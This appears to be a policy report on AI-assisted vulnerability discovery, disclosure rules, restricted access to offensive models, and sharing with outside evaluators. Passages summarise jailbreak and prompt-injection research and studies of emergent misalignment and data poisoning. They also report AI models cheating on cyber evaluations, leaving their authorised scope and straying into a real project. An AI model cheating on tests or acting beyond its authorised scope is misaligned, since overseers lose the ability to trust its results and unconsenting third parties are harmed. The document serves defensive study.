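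Models did worse on harder flaws in the spring. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts each at six flaws associated with Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. Those models are already old. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracked one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. No generally available model could find it in May, but one found it for $43 in July and another for about $4 in September. Xint sells automated security testing and chose the example, so the fall in price may not be typical.

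The best evidence on the other side comes from Echo, another security company. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search the same three projects. Of the 121 distinct issues that remained after checking, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. If models overlap so little, an agency might hope that other searches will miss a flaw it keeps secret.

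I don't think this hope is well founded. In HoF-Bench, when a model found a flaw at all, 62% of the time it did so in only some of four identical passes. A model that misses a flaw in one pass may find it in another, so a comparison based on a limited search will understate how many of the same flaws the models could find. Many people are also searching. If each search had only a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 50 independent searches would find it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real searches aren't independent, because people often use the same model on the same code, but this leads them to rediscover whatever that model finds easily. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists duplicate reports from people running the same tools among curl's problems.

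Echo's result is more interesting as evidence of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species from how many they have seen once and how many twice. For three searches, their formula gives at least roughly (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20), or 167, missed issues in addition to the 121 found. The estimate is crude because it rests on only three models and three projects, but it suggests that the code had many more flaws than any one search revealed.

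The old disagreement about disclosure is partly about how common flaws are. Disclosing a flaw makes software noticeably safer if flaws are scarce, but achieves less if they are plentiful, because an attacker who loses one finds another. Lbath and colleagues found no sign in the public records that old flaws were running out.

AI discovery weakens the case for keeping most flaws secret. A flaw that others will soon find may harm the public sooner, and it is more likely to stop working while an operation depends on it. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, an offensive security firm, calls an undisclosed flaw in heavily scanned software a "half-day". *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) advises buyers to assume that such a flaw has a shorter life. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an analysis by the cryptographer Matthew Green,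 who expects that software makers could use AI to remove flaws faster than governments can find usable ones.

An agency could reply that AI also makes replacements easier to find. It might keep each flaw for two months, use it, and move on to the next. If rediscovery rates are high, this would be rational for the agency but bad for everyone else, since at any moment it would be holding flaws that other people were about to find. No flaw would be kept long enough to come up for annual review. Public data don't yet show attackers benefiting from faster rediscovery. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable shortening of the time between disclosure and attack, although their figures would not include attacks that use undisclosed flaws.

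Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI will find so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep. Michael Daniel was the White House official responsible for that process under President Obama.

One useful change would be to check whether current models can find each flaw an agency keeps. The agency could copy HoF-Bench's method, giving an open-weight model the affected software without mentioning the flaw. It would run the model on its own isolated machines so that nothing leaked to a developer. It would run the search many times, without pointing to the right file, and repeat it whenever a much better model came out. Echo's search with GLM-5.3 cost about $22, so cost is not a good reason to skip the test. If the model found the flaw, the agency would have to assume that others could too, and disclose it unless it had a very strong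 reason to wait. A flaw the model missed would still not be safe to keep for long, but the board would have evidence about that particular flaw instead of relying on an average calculated in 2017.

### The charter's questions, applied to a model

Suppose a developer has a model somewhat better than GPT-6 Cyber, and is deciding whether to offer it to a few dozen organisations, to every vetted defender or to the public. The charter's four groups of considerations produce a sensible agenda:

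| Consideration | What the board asks about a flaw | What a reviewer could ask about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How many people use the product, and will they get a patch? | Which important software can it break, and can defenders fix what it finds before attackers have something similar? |
| Intelligence and policing | What would agencies lose by disclosure? | Would wider use close flaws that agencies rely on, or put the model in the hands of their targets? |
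| Commerce | How would industry react? | Which firms gain from early access, and which competitors or customers lose? |
| International relations | How would other governments react? | Which countries' hospitals and power companies have to wait? |

The most valuable feature to copy is probably the inclusion of people with different interests. At OpenAI, everyone involved in the decision works for the seller. Including a hospital group, an open-source maintainer, a small testing firm and a national cyber agency in the review would bring up harms, from both granting and withholding access, that a developer can easily miss. For example, the maintainer might say that another thousand reports will help nobody this month, and the hospital group might say that it needs the model now.

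Intelligence agencies should have a say, since they know most about what hostile states can do. But they also have a reason to prefer a slow release, because each new defender may fix a flaw the agencies are using. They should not be given the administrative role that the NSA has in the American process for keeping or disclosing flaws, which is the least convincing part of that process.

The charter's presumption in favor of disclosure is also worth copying, but it makes more sense for the flaws a model finds than for the model itself. Telling the maker about a flaw usually leads to a fix, after which knowledge of the flaw does little harm, whereas releasing a model doesn't fix anything by itself. The developer should therefore report these flaws unless there is a strong reason to delay.

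For the model, who bears the burden of proof should depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. With hosted access, the developer can close accounts, so it should have to justify continuing to exclude a type of qualified defender, such as individual researchers. Publishing weights is permanent, so anyone who wants to publish them should have to show that the benefit outweighs the harm. A developer could adopt these two presumptions without any new law.

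The charter's yearly review is too slow for a model. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM 5.3 came out four months after partners got Mythos Preview, and the two built complete exploits about equally often in a comparison by Anthropic, in 12% and 14% of attempts. On a yearly schedule, Anthropic would have reconsidered its restrictions eight months after anyone could download a comparable model. Reviewing the restrictions every three months, and whenever a rival or open-weight model reaches a similar level, would better match the pace of model releases. The restriction should lapse if nobody can give a current reason for it, because companies tend to leave existing rules in place.

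The board's middle options closely resemble offering products like Claude Security and having a developer run searches for organisations without access.

The comparison fails because a decision about a model covers thousands of flaws that nobody has found yet. The board considers one flaw in one product, so it can find out who uses the product and whether a patch is feasible. A reviewer could reduce the uncertainty about a model by having it search a representative sample of software, from browsers to hospital scanners, and checking how many of its findings the makers could fix within a month. But this test would not show what the model could do with tools built next year.

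A model can keep finding new flaws, so a reviewer also can't assume, as the board reasonably can, that a successful round of patching ends the risk.

The other large difference is that a company owns the model. When the board decides to keep a flaw, the agencies have to obey, and usually few others hold the same flaw. A company that restricts its model can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one, and it may lose customers. It also has a commercial reason to call a model too dangerous for general release, because the claim is good advertising. Outside reviewers would need access to the developer's test results to judge such a claim, and a government's legal powers determine whether it could make the developer grant that access or follow the reviewers' decision.

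### Flaws that agencies find with commercial models

An American agency that finds a zero-day using Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber should submit it under the charter's ordinary rule, because the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter makes no exception for how a flaw is found.

The exceptions could let an agency avoid this. It could hire a contractor that uses a commercial model but, like the FBI's contractor in the iPhone case, delivers only a working tool. If the agency never receives the technical details, it has little to submit. A non-disclosure agreement with the contractor could have the same effect. Developers can limit this by requiring customers to report any flaws they find using the developers' models, or at least by refusing contracts that forbid reporting. It is unclear whether a developer would insist on such terms with a government customer.

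The number of flaws is a practical problem even if every agency acts in good faith. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws. If one agency submitted the results of such a search, the review board would receive 15 times as many flaws as the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. To review them all within a year, a board that met monthly would have to consider 49 at each meeting. It would make more sense to disclose such flaws automatically and require agencies to argue for each of the few they want to keep.

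Using a hosted model also makes secrecy harder, because the developer's logs may contain the flaw and the exploit. d'Antoine has a related worry about the exploit trade, that a flaw could become worthless if it is found with a tool owned by a hostile third party. An agency could avoid this exposure by running the model in an isolated government facility, but then the developer couldn't see whether the agency was defending networks or stockpiling exploits.

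The White House has set up a separate body for flaws that AI discovers. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that it would share these flaws and get them patched. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the clearinghouse to help organisations decide what to patch first. A clearinghouse depends on companies' willingness to send it their findings, and they will be less willing if they suspect that the NSA can search those findings for flaws it could use before the maker sees them.

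The government could answer that suspicion by requiring that any flaw a company sends in for repair go to the maker at once, and by barring agencies from using it in the meantime. It could also publish an annual count of the flaws that agencies and their contractors found with commercial models, divided into those disclosed and those kept. The count would reveal no particular flaw, but it would show whether models that companies restrict for the sake of defence are also adding to the government's own stock of undisclosed flaws.

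## What does sharing with outside researchers gain, and how can it be done?

People outside the companies want offensive models for different reasons. Evaluators test how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work. Academics study how models behave and why. Independent researchers use models to look for flaws in other people's software. All three groups have found things that AI developers or software makers had missed, and they usually did so without a copy of the weights.

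### What evaluators have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of Britain's AISI. In 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take remote control for the length of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. It combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, so a team with expertise in only one of these areas might have missed it. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

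AISI spent part of the same year attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers.

OpenAI gave AISI unusual access for this work. According to CyberScoop, it provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, and the internal models that monitor for misuse. With access to the separate parts, a tester can work out which one stopped a request and what the model would have done without it, whereas someone attacking the finished product sees only that the request failed.

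Ordinary access is often enough to show that safeguards fail, while special access seems to help most with fixing them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors on *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. By combining simple, public techniques, the researcher found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that AISI also got round the safeguards of every system it tested for its 2025 trends report, although it found that the safeguards had improved.

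Outside tests can also correct what a developer believes about its model's behaviour. After UK AISI reported the July incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic investigated and published the results in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That July, UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A developer that relies on its own scores therefore needs someone to read the records of the attempts, preferably someone without a commercial interest.

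### What academics and bug hunters have found

In the academic paper *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The retrained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. GPT-4o is an old model, but the comparison suggests that developers of offensive models should present exploit-writing in training as authorised work.

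Academics have also studied *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful material in the text a model learns from. UK AISI worked on this with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. The researchers trained their own models, so no developer had to share a commercial model's weights.

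Independent researchers have used ordinary accounts on AI services to find serious software flaws. In May 2025 Sean Heelan used o3, then one of OpenAI's best public models, to examine the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He first asked it 100 times to find a flaw he already knew about, and it succeeded eight times. When he repeated the test with much more code, one answer described a serious flaw that neither he nor the kernel's maintainers had known about. He needed patience and enough knowledge to recognise the right answer among many wrong ones.

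Software makers with access to a stronger model have found many more bugs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs that Mozilla attributed to Mythos Preview were high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. It could use the model well because it already had engineers, testing equipment and a way to ship patches.

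For a lone researcher, finding a possible flaw may be the cheapest part of the job. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of each accepted report as

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *p*)

where *G* is the cost of generating candidate reports, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing patches and tests, and *T* of the maintainers' review. *N* is the number of candidates and *p* is the share that are real.

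Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to generate 1,000 candidate flaws at $5 each, then spends half an hour checking each one, at $100 an hour. One in ten is real, and each real flaw takes another four hours of patching and review. The total is $95,000, or $950 per accepted report. Only $50 of that is for the model, so free access would save the researcher about 5%. But a researcher who submitted all 1,000 candidates unchecked would shift $50,000 worth of checking to the maintainers. An access programme for independent researchers should therefore require them to confirm a flaw before reporting it, and ideally to send a patch.

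### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Evaluators can lose access for political reasons. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, which it had never before left out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did have access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

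In a short public explanation, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. However, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

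On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released two days before the report.

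It isn't certain that the White House caused Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did, but the request became public more than three weeks after the model's release, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The White House could plausibly have given an earlier instruction. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration had begun to dictate who got the newest models, although a White House official said it did not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). AISI's test of Astra would fit this account if the US government had already finished its own test.

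The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer line on international safety work. Butcher credits the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't require it. In a December letter to a parliamentary committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, said the company greatly valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it.

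The American argument is reasonable for a model about to go to hundreds of foreign companies. It is weaker for one government evaluator, which adds few accounts and may find problems the American testers miss. AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but the public version's classifiers would have hidden much of what the model could do, and any result would have come too late to affect the release. The two governments could avoid most of these problems by testing at the same time.

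### Ways of sharing

A developer can give researchers much of what they need without giving them a copy of the model:

| Way of sharing | What researchers gain | What the developer or public risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with logging | Measurements of skill, tests of safeguards, searches for flaws | Misuse through a stolen or dishonest account, until someone closes it |
| Supervised room or isolated server | Experiments on the model's internal workings | An insider copying files or carrying out secrets |
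| Testing done for others as a service | Findings for people who can't run the model themselves | Leaked findings; dependence on the tester's honesty and skill |
| Weaker derived tool | Practice, teaching and routine code review | Limited misuse; results that don't apply to the full model |
| Published methods and benchmarks | Fair comparisons and checks on companies' claims | Attackers learning the methods; models training on the test |
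| Weights under contract | Almost any experiment, with no need to ask again | A permanent loss after a single leak |

Hosted access is the best default because it serves most researchers and the developer can revoke it. But it needs to include more than the public product. The ExploitGym results, for example, came from models without their usual misuse safeguards. A university group doesn't fit easily into the commercial tiers, which Anthropic and OpenAI designed mainly for companies that defend systems or are paid to test them. A separate research tier could offer models with looser safeguards for use only on isolated test systems.

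Logging lets the developer see an evaluator's tests, which the evaluator may not want. The developer could train on them, even unintentionally, and this would make the next model's score less informative. Evaluators could hold back some tests until the last day of access, or the developer could keep the logs where only its security staff can read them.

A supervised room protects secrets better, but it tends to restrict what the researcher can publish. METR, the group whose staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring, also had access to internal data for a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive passages from the published version, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair of the committee, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December.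 Showing the full report to a second reader in confidence is a sensible compromise, because outsiders would learn whether the missing passages change the conclusions without learning what they contain.

Giving researchers the weights under contract is the riskiest option. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public message board. A contract would let Meta sue the person who leaked the weights, if it could identify that person, but Meta couldn't undo the leak. Few universities could protect a copy better than the leading developers protect theirs, and each additional holder increases the risk of a leak.

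### Which questions need the weights

Most research on offensive models needs only their outputs. These were enough for Heelan's search for flaws, and they are enough to measure how often a model builds a working exploit, acts outside its authorised scope or is jailbroken.

Researchers need access closer to a model's weights when they want to know why it behaves as it does. For example, they may have to examine the model's internal calculations as it runs to find out whether it can detect that it is being tested. They may also want to alter the model to check for hidden abilities, or to find out how cheaply a thief could remove its refusals. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only a model's answers will miss problems that such methods can reveal.

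Researchers can work with a model's weights without having a copy of them. A researcher can write the experiment, send it to an isolated server that holds the model, and get back only the results. The operator would limit how much data comes out and check that the results don't contain parts of the model. For retraining experiments, the developer can keep the altered copy on its own machines and delete it afterwards. Betley and colleagues did their main experiment this way, through a service that OpenAI already sold.

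Researchers can also start studying many questions on an open-weight model. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from Chinese developers, and nobody could have withdrawn its copies. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies for access or the ability to audit a model. But a finding about an open model may not hold for GPT-6 Cyber. It makes sense to develop the method on an open model first, then ask the restricted model's developer for a short, well-defined run on that model.

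### Repeating a result after the model has gone

A researcher who depends on a hosted model can lose access mid-study. The US export-control order cut off Mythos 5 in June, and the government restored access for some trusted American firms about two weeks later, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Developers also retire old versions and adjust safeguards without changing a model's name, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

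If the second team gets only a small grant of free credits, a real result could also appear not to replicate. AISI saw Astra leave its scope in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions were explicit. A team that could do only 43 runs, as many as AISI did with Mythos 5, would have a 16% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.996⁴³). It would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise makes later study possible but doesn't entitle anyone to run the models. Developers could also keep a fixed version of each restricted model available to approved evaluators for, say, two years, and give notice when its safeguards change. If a security problem forces a developer to withdraw the model sooner, its own staff could rerun a disputed experiment while an outside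 observer watches. Researchers can help by saving their complete transcripts and settings and sharing them without any live exploits, so that others can at least check the scoring.

### Protection for good-faith research

Laws against hacking depend heavily on permission, which makes unsolicited research risky. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, which it defines partly by whether the researcher tries to avoid harm. A later administration can drop this policy, and it doesn't prevent companies from suing or states from prosecuting. Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a defence for security researchers, who have campaigned for one for years.

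Researchers who test AI models often have a more immediate problem with the company's terms than with criminal law. Someone testing whether a model will help with an attack looks like someone planning one, and may lose their account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend them for testing safeguards. Universities or another independent body could vet the researchers to stop criminals from claiming the same protection. This would help with offensive models, provided the promise covered only the researcher's own test systems and required private disclosure of anything dangerous.

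No AI developer can promise researchers protection from legal action by third parties, however. If a researcher's agent strays into a hospital's network, as Mythos 5 strayed into a real software project, the hospital hasn't agreed to the test, and the researcher could face a lawsuit despite meaning no harm. It would be fairer to protect researchers who isolated the agent properly and reported the mistake at once than to judge them only by the outcome. The rules also need to be clear in advance, since Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed about a test Cathedral carried out under a published bug bounty programme.

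Disclosure can have large consequences even when the researcher behaves well. Jones reports that the export ban in June followed official concerns that someone could bypass the models' guardrails. AI Frontiers links the government's action to an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity. Security leaders objected that the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. If every defender can lose access to a model because of one report, some researchers may hesitate to make it, and a company has more reason to conceal it. Governments could make disclosure less risky by giving developers a short, fixed period to repair a safeguard before considering wider restrictions, unless people are already using the jailbreak to do serious harm.

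### Models trained to attack other AI systems

Developers also train models to attack AI systems, because people can't think of enough attacks. The attacking model gets feedback on whether each attack made the target misbehave, and uses it to improve. The developer then trains the target to resist these attacks.

Developers have mostly published how well using one model to attack another works, without releasing the attacking model. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind described using one language model to draw tens of thousands of offensive replies from another. DeepMind did not release the large model they used. In December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker it had trained against the agent in Atlas, its web browser, to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. OpenAI explained the general approach and gave an example, but did not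 release the attacker. It had trained the attacker with access to the target's private reasoning, which outsiders don't get, and hoped this would let the company find attacks before outsiders did.

Academics have tended to publish more. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere developed automated attacks on open-weight models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the companies first, then released their code, arguing that the techniques were simple enough for any determined team to discover. UK AISI has also been willing to publish, even though it is a government body. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

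In one respect, the case for publication is stronger here than it was for Metasploit. The developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent, whereas thousands of clinics each have to install a patch. But a jailbreak often has no complete fix, and an attack that works on one model may work on another whose developer hasn't heard about it. Nobody can update open-weight copies already downloaded.

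The method and the measured results are usually worth publishing once the affected developers have had time to respond, because other researchers need them to build and check defences. The case for releasing a trained attacker that works against current products is weaker, because it saves a criminal the cost of training one and its owner can't recall it. Small AI companies still need access to such an attacker, since few could afford to build their own. AISI, CAISI or a large developer could run it for them as a service and give each company only the attacks that worked on its own system. Permission would be easier to check than in ordinary penetration testing, because the company could provide a test copy of its product.

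## How much time does restricted access buy, and is the time used?

Developers restrict offensive models mainly to give defenders a head start. If browser makers and volunteer maintainers can use a model some months before criminals have anything as good, they can fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have found first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing. The plan works only if attackers take a while to catch up and defenders repair software quickly in the meantime.

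Restricting access to Mythos can keep criminals from using it, but this helps defenders only until another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model for anyone to download. Their head start therefore runs from the day they get Mythos to the day of that release.

### How far behind the open models are

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The estimate uses an index that gives each model one cybersecurity score. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

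The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), and a little below Mythos Preview (165). Counting from those March and April releases to October gives a lag of six to seven months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171.

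A head start is better measured up to the date the open model came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so attackers waited four to five months for a model of that standard. The longer figure measures how old the best open model's abilities were in October, and it keeps growing until someone releases a better open model.

Some of the scores come from only a few tests. A single score also hides large differences between skills. According to figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly more than Mythos 5, but completed 130 ExploitGym tasks in six-hour attempts, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. About two months after Mythos 5 came out, the open model had therefore caught up at reproducing known flaws but was still far behind at building exploits. This difference favours defenders, who can often repair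 a flaw without a finished exploit.

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by running its own hacking tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open model from June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities because it didn't try to get their best performance.

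The lag has roughly held since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

The lag in general ability may be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

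| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) or Opus 4.5 (November 2025), depending on the task | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months by October; 4 to 5 at release |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |
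| Raschka, December, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best public models | 93 days |

Defenders can reasonably plan for five months, and a cautious defender would plan for three. Developers have found the timing hard to predict. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out less than three months later, and by the end of September Anthropic's researchers had written that such models "have now arrived".

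### What attackers already do with AI

Attackers began using AI well before open models reached this level. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, notes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign run almost entirely by AI. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. This is probably the attack on Taiwan's government described in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in that attack.

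In these cases AI carried out the steps of an intrusion. There is much less evidence that criminals use it to produce zero-days. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in zero-day use by mid-September and suspected that attackers didn't need zero-days because years-old flaws still get them in. Many attackers don't need a software flaw. In its 2025 figures, cited by Pesoli and colleagues, Verizon attributes 20% of breaches to an exploited vulnerability, 22% to stolen or abused passwords and 16% to phishing. Repairing every flaw that Mythos can find would still leave passwords and phishing as ways in.

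The flaws that Anthropic has found rarely turn up in attacks either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The low number could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, concludes. It could also mean that the head start worked, since a flaw usually enters the catalogue when a fix is released.

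October was worse. So many critical flaws were disclosed, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained. Some of the surge in disclosed flaws reflects defenders doing their job, and it does not by itself show a surge in attacks. These figures would also exclude zero-days that attackers have used without anyone noticing, so the evidence gives a minimum for attackers' use of AI.

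### From a finding to an installed patch

Suppose Mythos finds a possible flaw in an open-source library that the clinic's booking program uses. Someone has to reproduce the problem and decide whether it is real, a step called *triage*. Someone then has to report it to the library's maintainer, who writes a fix, tests it and releases a new version. The makers of the booking program have to adopt that version, and the clinic remains open to attack through the flaw until it installs the update.

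Anthropic publishes counts for the flaws it finds in open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) set them beside VulnCheck's analysis. These are the numbers for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The model produced a finding | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| They judged it valid | About 6,000 (94.2%) |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
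| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown |

Some maintainers asked for every report, including those nobody had checked, so the rows are not strict subsets of one another. The 94.2% applies only to the sixth of the findings that somebody reviewed. The findings counted as valid include duplicates and flaws the maintainers don't want to fix.

VulnCheck gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. That number rose by only 15 between early September and November, while total findings rose by 11,813. The figure of 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report, so it is the better measure of how much software is safer, but it is still only 12% of the reports.

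This is partly because many of the reports were new. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 reports awaiting a fix in early September and another 202 marked as fixed. More than half of the November total had therefore reached maintainers within the previous two months. But even if all 629 fixes were for reports counted in September, maintainers had fixed only about 27% of that older group.

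The counts also leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch without announcement. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but nobody has published how many they fixed. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of Glasswing most likely to have used its time well. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest what a well-staffed company can do.

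Anthropic's first bottleneck is triage. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them. Anthropic's OSS Scanner lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Maintainers get the information sooner, but they also take on the triage that Anthropic couldn't keep up with.

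The curl project shows how much work that can be. Daniel Stenberg said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision. Since 26 October curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. That saves the maintainers some private correspondence, but attackers can read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

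Maintainers might fix flaws faster if the reports were better. Through its own small search, KIberblick has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each checked by a person and accompanied by a reproducible demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick averaged eight reports per project and Anthropic seven and a half, so the number of reports can't fully explain Anthropic's lower fix rate. However, the comparison favors KIberblick's own service, and Anthropic's reports may concern harder flaws or busier projects.

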